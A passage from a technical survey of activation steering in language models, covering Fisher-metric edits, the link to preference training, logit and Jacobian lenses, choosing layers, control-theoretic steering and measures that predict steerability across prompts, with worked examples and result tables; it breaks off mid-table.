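where J is now the Jacobian from the edited place to the final activation, and H is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors under the model's own probabilities. The matrix G is a Fisher metric, which assigns a cost to each direction in the residual stream. The cheapest edit that changes the log-odds by b, to first order, minimises ½ δᵀGδ subject to g·δ = b. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Gδ must be a multiple of g, so if G is invertible,

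δ = b G⁻¹g / (gᵀG⁻¹g)

In practice G is close to singular, so one adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it before inverting it. If G is the identity, δ points along g.

For example, let g = (2, 1), and let G be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so that movement in the first coordinate changes the predictions much more than movement in the second. The step along the gradient that raises the log-odds by 0.1 is (0.04, 0.02), and it produces a KL divergence of 0.080. The step that achieves the same increase with the smallest KL divergence is about (0.002, 0.096). It is about twice as long, but its KL divergence is only 0.005.

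Wang and colleagues tested their method on verb forms, such as turning "run" into "runs". Their g is partly a difference in means, because they take the mean difference between paired verb forms at the output and map it back to an earlier layer with Jᵀ. They measured how much each method disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens when the target concept changed by the same amount. The table gives the median disturbance relative to the Fisher method, for early and middle layers of the two larger models and for early to late layers of GPT-2 Small.

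| Model | Difference-in-means vector | Step along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.22 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.77 | 2.45 |

The Fisher method had the lowest median disturbance in each model, although the difference-in-means vector did better in about three cases out of ten. The two columns are only roughly comparable because they cover different numbers of cases. Still, on Qwen3-8B the plain gradient disturbed unrelated predictions more than the difference in means did, so a large slope per unit length doesn't make a vector selective.

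Those edits are specific to one context. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi builds a reusable vector. He averages the log-odds gradients from four donor prompts and rescales the mean with a Fisher metric averaged over four reference prompts, whose predictions the edit should preserve. He then adds the result to eight new prompts without computing their gradients. On four models of 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with objectives of preferring true answers and avoiding sycophancy, the average log-odds on the new prompts rose in all 24 settings. For the same change on the donor prompts, an update without the Fisher correction disturbed the reference text about three to six times as much. That text continued the same four prompts used to compute the metric, so the benefit of the correction may be smaller on other text. The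 averages over new prompts also don't show whether the update worked on each one.

### The link to preference training

Preference training also pushes log-odds in a chosen direction, usually by changing the weights. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training data are pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and a frozen copy of the model serves as a reference. For answers of one token, the loss on a pair is

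−log σ(β(M − M_ref))

where M is the margin of the preferred token over the other, M_ref is the same margin in the frozen copy, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. After the final normalisation M = w·h, where w is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The derivative of the loss with respect to h is therefore

−β σ(−β(M − M_ref)) w

Only the factor in front of w varies between examples, so the direction stays the same. Jafari and colleagues describe how Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) use this identity to treat DPO as approximate steering, in which training moves the final activation by about the same vector on every example.

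The identity alone doesn't establish that. Jafari and colleagues point out that w is constant only for a fixed pair of tokens, and that getting a common direction across pairs takes a further local approximation. The identity also holds only after the final normalisation and, for longer answers, only at the position where the two texts first diverge. DPO adjusts weights, and changing them may not be able to move every activation along w.

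Multiple-choice questions show how much the fixed pair matters. If the preferred answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, w points in opposite directions in the two halves. At the start of training every M equals M_ref, so the factors are equal and the average push on the final activation is zero. No fixed vector added there can favour the correct answer on every question, because it shifts the margin of A over B in the same direction each time. A fixed vector added at an earlier layer may work better, because later layers can turn it into support for A on one question and for B on another.

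One can also apply preference training to the steering vector instead of the weights. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) does this because averaged activation differences often represent the target behaviour inaccurately. With the DPO loss above and the unsteered model as the reference, the first descent step from v = 0 is a positive multiple of β ḡ/2, so it points along the mean gradient. Later steps use gradients at the steered activations, so the vector's direction can come to differ from that of ḡ.

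### Steering vectors from a fine-tuned adapter

Kunda and colleagues, as described earlier, get their steering vectors by differentiating an activation with respect to the strength of a fine-tuned weight update. Each update is a LoRA adapter, a low-rank matrix ΔW that fine-tuning adds to a frozen weight matrix W. With the weights W + αΔW, the activation at a chosen layer is

h(x, α) = h(x, 0) + α ∂h/∂α + r

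where x is the input, the derivative is taken at α = 0, and r is the remainder. The derivative varies with x, and the steering vector is its mean over a dataset, which is the fixed vector with the smallest average squared distance from the individual derivatives.

Linear layers show both sources of error. Let h = Wx and ΔW = baᵀ, so the adapter adds α(a·x)b to h. The direction b is the same for every input, but the amount depends on a·x. If a·x is 1 on one input and 3 on another, the average vector is 2b, which is too long for the first input and too short for the second. The remainder is zero here because h is linear in α. If two successive layers have adapters, their effects multiply and produce terms in α².

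For one adapter, Kunda and colleagues bound the remainder by

|r| ≤ ½ α² Σᵢ max |∂²hᵢ/∂α²|

where the sum runs over the coordinates of h and each maximum over strengths between 0 and α. With several adapters, a matrix of second derivatives replaces each single one. For the error from averaging, let L be the largest distance between two inputs in the dataset, and let Q be the largest rate at which the derivative ∂h/∂α changes as x moves. Any two derivatives then differ by at most QL. The mean squared distance from an average is half the mean squared distance between pairs, so the averaging error is at most L²Q²/2. In the linear example with a and b of length 1 and inputs that differ by 2 along a, the bound is 2 and the actual error is 1.

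These maxima take a lot of compute to find in a full model. When Kunda and colleagues merge adapters, they instead penalise second-derivative estimates that take less compute, and they report that the resulting vectors steer more accurately. Both bounds apply to the activation at one layer. In a prediction of the log-odds, the remainder r contributes an error of g·r to first order, which is at most |g||r|. The curvature of all the later layers adds further error.

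## How the prediction depends on the layer

The same steering vector can have a large slope at one layer and zero slope at another, because the gradient g differs between layers. An edit after layer 5 of a 32-layer model changes the input to the remaining 27 layers and can change each of their outputs.

By the chain rule, the gradients before and after a layer whose update has the Jacobian A satisfy

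g_before·v = g_after·v + g_after·(Av)

The last term is the layer's response. In the two-dimensional example, adding v = (1, 0) after the last layer gives a slope of 0.634. Suppose one more layer follows the edit. If it doubles the vector to (2, 0), the slope rises to 1.27. If it turns the vector to (0, 1), the slope becomes −0.475, and the edit favours the other token. If its response is (−1, 0), the response cancels the vector and the slope is zero.

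Small effects compound over many layers. Twenty layers that each lengthen the vector by 5 per cent, without turning it, multiply the slope by 2.65, while twenty that each shorten it by 5 per cent multiply the slope by 0.36.

Researchers usually compute a new difference-in-means vector at each layer, so v changes along with g. If a layer were linear, with the same A for every prompt, these changes would cancel exactly. The mean difference after the layer would be (I + A)v, and its slope there would equal the slope of v before the layer. In the earlier example with a ReLU layer, (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5), and the slope is 0.396 both for (1, 0) before the layer and for (1, 0.5) after it. When recomputed vectors have different slopes at different layers, either the layers must respond differently to different prompts, or attention must have brought in information from other token positions.

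### The logit lens as a shortcut

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. Putting that activation into the last layer's gradient formula gives an estimate of the slope, called the lens slope, without a backward pass.

The estimate can be far off. Before the ReLU layer in the example, where the activation is (3, 2.5), the lens slope of (1, 0) is 0.653, about two thirds too high. The lens also predicts the wrong token, because it gives a margin of 0.362 when the model's actual margin is −0.566.

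A tuned lens is meant to correct this by training one linear map (plus a constant) per layer to reproduce the model's final predictions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* relays the objection that such a map learns which activations accompany an answer, not which ones cause it. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead replaces the identity with J̄, an average Jacobian from the intermediate layer to the last one. Apart from the final normalisation, w·(J̄v) estimates the average slope of v, and new prompts require no new backward pass.

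According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), edits along the lens's token directions have strong effects only in a continuous band of layers in the middle of a standard transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is most informative in layers between about 38 and 92 per cent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Predicting which concepts respond

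The logit lens ignores the later layers, but it may still help predict steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests this with linear accuracy, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first in the whole vocabulary. Computing linear accuracy at every layer takes one forward pass per prompt.

Billa first compared five dissimilar tasks, including arithmetic and geography, and found no significant relation between a task's linear accuracy and its response to steering (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = 0.18). Because the tasks also differed in prompt format and number of answers, Billa then wrote 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia, solid and liquid, or even and odd. Most families have about 22 items per answer, with each item used in four templates.

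For each family, Billa chose one answer as the target. The steering vector at a layer was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on the other prompts. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose. Billa then compared the largest rise at any layer with the highest linear accuracy at any layer. This worked for 24 families on Gemma-2-2B and 23 on each of the other models.

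| Model | ρ, all families | ρ, families with peak accuracy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 families) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12 families) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10 families) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13 families) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14 families) |

The last column matters because many families had almost no linear accuracy and almost no steering effect. These families raise the correlation without showing that the measure can rank the families that do respond to steering. Excluding them removes much of the correlation on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. On the other three models, most of the correlation remains, but it is based on few families.

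Some families with high accuracy are exceptions. On Gemma-2-2B, the even/odd family reached a linear accuracy of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. Billa names gender as another exception, arguing that its starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement. It is unclear whether gender is an exception, because the rise is 0.012 in Billa's discussion but 0.151 in the table of families.

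### Choosing a layer

Billa compared linear accuracy with the steering effect at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, using the five original tasks. Over the 130 combinations of task and layer, the rank correlation was 0.78. But both quantities tend to rise with depth, and the partial correlation controlling for layer number was only 0.51. This second figure is not a rank correlation, so the size of the drop is approximate. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so the 130 combinations amount to far fewer independent observations.

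A simpler rule, always steering at the second-to-last layer, did nearly as well. It gave at least 99 per cent of the best available effect on three tasks, 92 per cent on arithmetic and 79 per cent on geography. Steering at the layer with the highest linear accuracy gave at least 99 per cent on all five tasks, but only after Billa excluded the final layer. The final layer had the highest linear accuracy on geography, and steering there lost nearly the whole effect.

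Steering at the middle layer, a common default, failed on these tasks. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the target's probability rose by 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other four tasks. Billa found the same pattern in generated text. Adding a vector from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 did not change the completion.

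All these effects are changes in probability, which can be tiny even when the log-odds change a lot. If steering raises the target's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001, its log-odds rise by 2.3, but the change in probability rounds to 0.000. The target may well start that low on prompts with a different correct answer. The results at layer 13 therefore show that steering there had no useful effect at the strengths tested, but they don't rule out a nonzero slope in the log-odds.

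Two of Billa's other measurements show why steering can fail at a layer that looks promising. A trained classifier could separate the target prompts from the others with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, although steering at early layers had no measurable effect. In thousands of dimensions, some direction nearly always separates two groups of prompts, but the later layers may not respond to it. Billa also added small random vectors and measured how far the logits moved per unit of vector length. More sensitive layers tended to have weaker steering effects (ρ = −0.71). The response to random vectors reflects the average size of the gradients, whereas a steering vector's slope also depends on its length and its angle to g.

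### Why the readout isn't additive

Billa explains the correlations by treating the model's output as approximately additive. Let C stand for the final normalisation followed by the output matrix, and d for the steering vector at strength 1. The claim is

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

If this were true, the effect of steering would be C(d), the logits the model would produce if the steering vector were its whole activation.

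The two-dimensional example shows that the additive formula is false. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the margin is −0.57 for C(h) and 2.83 for C(d), so the formula predicts a total of 2.26. The true margin at (4, 4) is 0, and the first-order estimate is 0.07. The additive formula's error is even larger for smaller edits, because normalisation discards the length of d. C(0.1d) equals C(d), so the formula still predicts 2.26 at a strength of 0.1, where the true margin is −0.50.

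For RMSNorm, the correct relation weights each part by its length:

C(h + αd) = (|h| C(h) + α|d| C(d)) / |h + αd|

At α = 1 in the example, C(d) has a weight of 1/5.66, or 0.18, instead of 1. So C(d) indicates which tokens the vector favours, but not how strongly. This may be why the target's score in C(d) still correlated with the steering effect, at 0.73 to 0.84 on three models. Even the corrected relation is exact only after the last layer, because C leaves out the response of any later layers. The measured correlations don't depend on Billa's derivation, so they remain valid, but they need another explanation.

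### Vectors that work in early layers

Billa advises that a concept whose linear accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer will barely respond to a difference-in-means vector. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found counterexamples with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Nadaf computed these vectors as the difference in means between prompts with worked examples of the task and prompts without them, and tested 12 tasks on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked even though the correct answer almost never appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens at any layer. The reverse, where the answer appeared but steering failed, occurred in only three. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the answers could be decoded with the lens only from about layer 28.

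The two studies use vectors for different kinds of task. Billa's vectors favour one fixed token, such as "Paris", and a late edit can raise its logit directly. A vector for opposites must favour "cold" after "hot" but "small" after "big". If it were added after the last layer, it would push towards the same tokens on both prompts, but if it is added at an early layer, the later layers can combine it with the word in the prompt. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that applying the output matrix to function vectors, as the logit lens does, gave incoherent lists of tokens, even for vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy. The logit lens is a poor guide to such a vector's slope. The gradient takes the later layers into account, but Nadaf reports the best result over strengths from 0.5 to 5, and a first-order estimate may also fail at the higher strengths.

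The best layer also differs between models. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a search over every layer of 14 models for the best place to add a vector for analogies. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, responded best at layer 15, and the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42, at layer 5. The best layers for the instruction-tuned versions were 11 for Llama and 18 for Gemma. The early layer in base Gemma may not mean much, because steering there scored only 1.36 on the study's combined quality measure, compared with 3.90 for the tuned version. But the results show that a good layer in one model can't simply be reused in another, even in a tuned version of the same model.

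The same study tried to locate the best layer without steering, by finding where the analogy vector stops changing direction from one layer to the next. This put the transition at layer 20 in the tuned Gemma-2-2B and layer 46 in the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, but the best layers were 9 and 25. A stable direction doesn't imply a large slope. *Where to Steer* (2026) adds that the best layer varies between inputs to the same model, and proposes learning to choose it from the input's representation. For small edits, comparing the prompt's own slopes at each layer is more direct.

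### Linearising one layer at a time

One can also approximate each layer separately and join the approximations together. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, do this to plan edits at all layers at once. They compute the mean activation at each layer over prompts that show the desired behaviour, and take the layer's Jacobian at that mean. If δₖ is an activation's deviation from the mean at layer k, Bₖ is the Jacobian of the whole layer (I + A in the notation above) and uₖ is the edit, then

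δₖ₊₁ ≈ Bₖ δₖ + uₖ

Because the matrices stay fixed for all later prompts, they are useful only if a layer's Jacobian is similar from prompt to prompt. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored the alignment of their strongest directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. They report similar results on Qwen and Llama models.

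The score compares the directions in which the layers' outputs move, but not the input directions that cause the movement. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a steering vector has the same slope on two prompts. Suppose one Jacobian maps (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to zero, while another maps (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to zero. Their score is 1 because both produce output only along (1, 0), but the first leaves the steering vector (1, 0) unchanged and the second maps it to zero.

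The approximation introduces two errors at each layer. One is the layer's curvature, which grows with the square of the deviation. The other arises because the mean activations do not form an actual run of the model: passing the mean at one layer through the next layer does not give exactly the mean there. A gradient from the prompt itself avoids this second error. Skifstad and colleagues bound the size of the deviation at layer k by

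|δₖ| ≤ Pₖ,₁ |δ₁| + Σᵢ Pₖ,ᵢ₊₁ (|εᵢ| + ½ Lᵢ |δᵢ|²)

where the sum runs over the layers before k, εᵢ is the mismatch between the means, Lᵢ limits the curvature, and each P is the most that the layers in between can stretch a deviation, with the control edits included. Suppose that each layer adds an error of 0.1. If every layer also shrinks the existing error by 20 per cent, the total after ten layers is 0.45. If every layer enlarges it by 20 per cent, the total is 2.6.

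In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. This is a weak test, because Skifstad and colleagues estimated Lᵢ from errors in sampled runs instead of proving a limit. On unfamiliar inputs, such as Japanese prompts steered towards activations from computer code, the bound became looser, but the deviation remained stable.

Feedback limits the build-up of errors. Before each edit, the controller measures the activation's coordinate along vₖ, the difference-in-means vector scaled to length 1, and compares it with a target βₖ:

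uₖ = (βₖ − vₖ·hₖ) Kₖ vₖ

If earlier edits had less effect than the linear model predicted, the remaining gap is larger, so the next edit is larger too. The target is a chosen number λ times the original length of the difference-in-means vector at that layer, since activation sizes vary between layers. The matrix Kₖ comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory. This method works backward from the last layer, balancing how far the activations miss the targets against the size of the edits, and uses the Jacobians to account for each edit's effect on later layers.

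Skifstad and colleagues measured how often steered models continued a prompt with toxic text. They compared their method with two PID controllers, which correct an error according to its present size, its running total and its latest change. One controller applies corrections computed in advance, while the other measures the error during the run and uses the same targets as their method, but no Jacobians. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

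| Model | Unsteered | PID, computed in advance | PID with feedback | Feedback and Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Feedback made a large difference only on Qwen, and the two PID methods also differ in their targets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Using the Jacobians reduced toxicity further on all three models. On Gemma, however, it also raised the text's perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model.

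A separate test on highly toxic prompts compared the two feedback methods at equal values of λ. With λ = 1 on Llama-3-8B, toxicity was 2.7 per cent with PID, the simpler method, and 13.2 per cent with the Jacobians. With λ = 2, PID reduced toxicity to 0.3 per cent but produced repetitive text in which only 4 per cent of the words were distinct, compared with 26 per cent without steering. With the Jacobians, toxicity was 3.7 per cent and 17 per cent of the words were distinct. Accounting for the later layers helped mainly when the target was far from the model's ordinary activations, where PID's larger edits degraded the text.

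## One vector applied to many prompts

A steering vector stays the same from prompt to prompt, but the gradient does not. Write gᵢ for the gradient on prompt i, and let Mᵢ be the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour over the answer that doesn't. The slope on that prompt is gᵢ·v, and a small edit changes Mᵢ by about α gᵢ·v. The average change is therefore about α ḡ·v, where ḡ is again the mean gradient. This average depends on the gradients only through their mean, while the spread depends on how they differ:

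variance of the changes ≈ α² vᵀΣv

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients across prompts.

Suppose that four prompts have slopes of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4. The mean slope is 0.35, and the standard deviation, 0.48, is larger than the mean. At a strength α of 0.1, the log-odds change by 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and −0.04. The average change is 0.035, but you can't tell from the average alone that the fourth prompt moves the wrong way. Doubling α doubles all four changes, including the one in the wrong direction. A quarter of the prompts move the wrong way at any positive strength for which the first-order formula holds.

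Choosing v for the largest average slope can make this worse. If two prompts have gradients (4, 1) and (−3, 1), the unit vector along their mean has slopes of 2.68 and −0.45. The vector (0, 1) has a slope of 1 on both prompts, so its average slope is about a tenth lower, but it moves both prompts in the right direction. Kunda and colleagues likewise argue that their adapter-based vectors should depend less on the prompt if the underlying derivatives vary less across the dataset.

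In a fully linear model, the slope would be the same on every prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a law in which the log-odds of a concept grow in proportion to the steering strength, at a rate that doesn't depend on the prompt's activation. The derivation assumes that the log-odds M are a linear function of the activation h, with weights proportional to the steering vector v, so M = k v·h + b for constants k and b. The gradient g is then kv on every prompt, and every slope equals k|v|². In practice, however, measured slopes vary widely between prompts.

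### Steerability as a fitted slope

Most researchers have measured slopes from steered runs, without gradients. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steer a model at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and record the logit margin at each. They fit a line to the margins by least squares and call its slope the steerability. They compute it for single prompts and, using average margins, for whole datasets. Because the seven strengths are the same for every prompt, a dataset's steerability equals the average of its prompts' steerabilities and doesn't show how much they vary.

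The fitted slope is not the slope at zero. Since the seven strengths sum to zero, the least-squares formula reduces to

s = Σ αₖ M(αₖ) / Σ αₖ²

Suppose that the margin follows a cubic curve, M(α) = M(0) + aα + bα² + cα³, where a is the slope at zero, g·v. The squares of the seven strengths sum to 7 and their fourth powers to 12.25. The b terms cancel, because every positive strength has a negative partner, and the result is

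s = a + 1.75c

With only the strengths 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, nothing cancels, and the fitted slope is a + 1.5b + 2.2c.

In the two-dimensional example with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the margin has a slope of 0.634 at zero strength. A line fitted to the exact margins at all seven strengths has a slope of 0.631, but one fitted to only the four strengths from 0 upwards has a slope of 0.534. The symmetric range removes most of the error because the curve bends mainly in one direction.

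The fitted slope can even have the opposite sign from a. If a = −0.2, b = 0 and c = 0.3, the slope over the seven strengths is 0.325, so the prompt has positive steerability. A small edit still moves the margin the wrong way. The margin falls by 0.06 at a strength of 0.5, but rises by 0.10 at a strength of 1.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues repeated their fits over other ranges of steering strength and found the same overall trends, so curvature probably doesn't determine which datasets look easy to steer. This check doesn't show how close any single prompt's steerability is to gᵢ·v.

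### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early work on steering vectors mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues say they were the first to analyse how steering's effect varies between individual prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or goals. For each dataset, they built a difference-in-means vector from 40 per cent of the questions and tested it on another 50 per cent. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

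For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between prompts, and some prompts, called anti-steerable, had negative values. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable. The prompts usually formed a single cluster when the median steerability was high, but often formed two when it was low, sometimes on opposite sides of zero.

The answer letters explain some of these double clusters. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the behaviour's answer by 0.35 per unit of strength, and also raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.5 on every question. Its slope is then 0.85 on prompts where A shows the behaviour and −0.15 on prompts where B does. If each letter shows the behaviour on half of the prompts, the mean slope is still 0.35, but the vector makes the behaviour's answer less likely on half of them.

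Tan, Chanin and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had randomised the letters in the training data. The favoured letter was B in a dataset of questions about corrigibility and A in one about self-awareness. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These two biases explained much of the variance between prompts in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

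Balanced training data can cancel a constant difference between the letters when v is computed, but later layers can still turn v into support for one letter because their response isn't used to compute v. Correcting the model's initial preference for a letter doesn't fix this, since it shifts the margin at zero steering without changing the slopes.

Changing the instructions also changes the gradients. In one test, Tan, Chanin and colleagues told the model that it believed humans were watching it, then applied a vector built without that instruction. Across datasets, steerability with and without such changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. Vectors transferred slightly better when the unsteered margins in the two settings were similar. However, the correlation between the gap in margins and the relative steerability was weak (ρ = −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen),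 and two prompts with the same margin can have quite different gradients.

In a follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at strength 1 and measured the change in each prompt's margin instead of fitting a slope. They used 36 datasets of the same kind, each with 250 training questions and 500 test questions. The margin moved the wrong way for about a third of the test prompts, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. These prompts may not all have negative slopes at zero strength, since a margin can rise at first and then fall below its starting value by strength 1.

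They also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. For the same behaviour, the vectors had pairwise cosines of only 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the effects of two kinds of vector often had a correlation above 0.8 across datasets. Across single prompts, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative.

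Under the formula, two vectors can have the same average slope but fail on different prompts. For the earlier pair of prompts, with gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), the vector (1, 0.5) has slopes of 2.5 and −0.5, and the vector (1, −0.5) has slopes of −0.5 and 2.5. The average is 1 for both, but each vector has a negative slope on the prompt where the other succeeds.

### Agreement among the training differences

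Braun looked for a property of the training data that would predict which datasets produce vectors that steer well. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for training pair i, so that v is the mean of the dᵢ. Directional agreement is the average cosine between dᵢ and v. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement correlated with larger average effects and with fewer prompts that moved the wrong way. Both rank correlations were statistically significant.

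Part of this relation may come from the length of v. Because v is the mean of the differences, the average of dᵢ·v is |v|². If every difference has the same length L, it follows that

|v| = L × (average cosine between dᵢ and v)

For example, averaging two differences of length 1 that lie 60 degrees to either side of their mean gives a vector of length 0.5. In Braun's measurements, a typical training difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with v would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

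A shorter vector has proportionally smaller slopes, so at strength 1 it gives a weaker push whatever its direction. Low agreement would therefore go with small average effects even if all the vectors pointed in equally good directions. To first order, though, length can't explain the wrong-way prompts, because multiplying v by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any gᵢ·v. The lower share of wrong-way prompts is therefore better evidence than the average effects that agreement is related to direction.

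Close agreement among the training differences does not guarantee reliable steering. Training prompts that included instructions produced differences that agreed much more closely with each other. For most datasets, with instructions and no answer attached, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. These vectors did not steer more reliably than the others. A likely reason is that each difference contains the same contrast between an encouraging and a discouraging instruction, which makes the differences agree whether or not the later layers use that contrast to choose an answer.

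### Separation between the two groups

Braun's other predictor measures how far apart the positive and negative activations lie. Each activation is reduced to one number, its coordinate along v, and the discriminability index compares the gap between the two groups with the variation inside them:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½ (variance₊ + variance₋))

If the group means are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives d′ = 4 and little overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1 and a lot of overlap. Higher values of d′ again went with larger effects and fewer prompts on which the effect was in the wrong direction.

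All these results come from one model released in 2023. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personality and opinions, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. They computed the vector and the measures of separation from half of each dataset, and measured steerability, defined as the same fitted slope, on the other half. They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

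Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

where the total variance sums over all coordinates. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models. Directional agreement did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. A measure of the dimension of the set of differences did poorly, at 0.16 to 0.39. After they controlled for layer, the pooled correlation for SNR was 0.74, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Controlling for dataset left the ordinary correlation at 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.56, so the ratio is less dependable for ranking the layers within one dataset.

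The length of v needs a separate check here too, because SNR has |v|² in its numerator. Bhattarai and Alhanai provide one for the 26 personality and opinion datasets. The table gives rank correlations with steerability.

| Model | SNR | Length of v alone | Variance within the groups alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | −0.57 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 0.74 | −0.59 |
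| Gemma 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.44 | −0.31 |

On the Qwen and Gemma models, vector length alone ranks the combinations of dataset and layer almost as well as SNR does, but on the Llama models, dividing by the variance improves the ranking considerably. Scaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would show more directly how well SNR predicts the effect of a vector's direction.

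*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares the size of the activation difference with steering performance for 50 behaviours and reports no meaningful relation. It measures performance by how strongly a trait appears in the model's responses. This can differ from the change in log-odds between two fixed answers, so the result doesn't directly conflict with finding a relation between size and the change in log-odds.

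To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from known directions. One direction carried the contrast between the two groups, and random subsets of many others acted as noise. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and the true contrast direction. They conclude that separation shows how well the training data recover the direction that represents the behaviour.

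However, the artificial activations don't feed into any output, so they have no gradient. A vector can recover the contrast perfectly and still have a slope of zero. For example, if the positive activations cluster tightly around (1, 0) and the negative ones around (−1, 0), then v = (2, 0), the directional agreement is close to 1, and d′ can be arbitrarily large. If the gradient is (0, 1), adding v doesn't change the log-odds to first order.

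The usual way of building steering vectors can cause such a mismatch. The training activations come from the position of the answer letter, after the model has processed it. The margin depends on the position just before, where the model predicts the letter, and Tan, Chanin and colleagues add the vector there. The vector may therefore represent which answer appeared in the text without helping the model produce that answer.

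### Predicting the slope of a single prompt

Directional agreement, d′ and SNR use only activations from the training pairs. Billa's linear accuracy metric also uses the output matrix, through the logit lens. Linear accuracy on a Gemma model even predicted steering effects on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Similarly, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that a dataset's steerability on Llama and on Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77. Gradients don't transfer between models in this way because the coordinates of two models' residual streams are unrelated.

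Each of these measures gives one value for a whole dataset or concept at a given layer, so they can't be used to predict which prompts in a dataset will move the wrong way. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make predictions for single prompts. They steered three models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts each, at many strengths, and had another model label every response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. They then trained a classifier to predict the label by comparing activations with and without steering over the first few generated tokens. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. This score combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the three labels. They also observed that outcomes varied less between prompts than between concepts.

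The gradient differs from all of these in what it requires:

| Predictor | Information used | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
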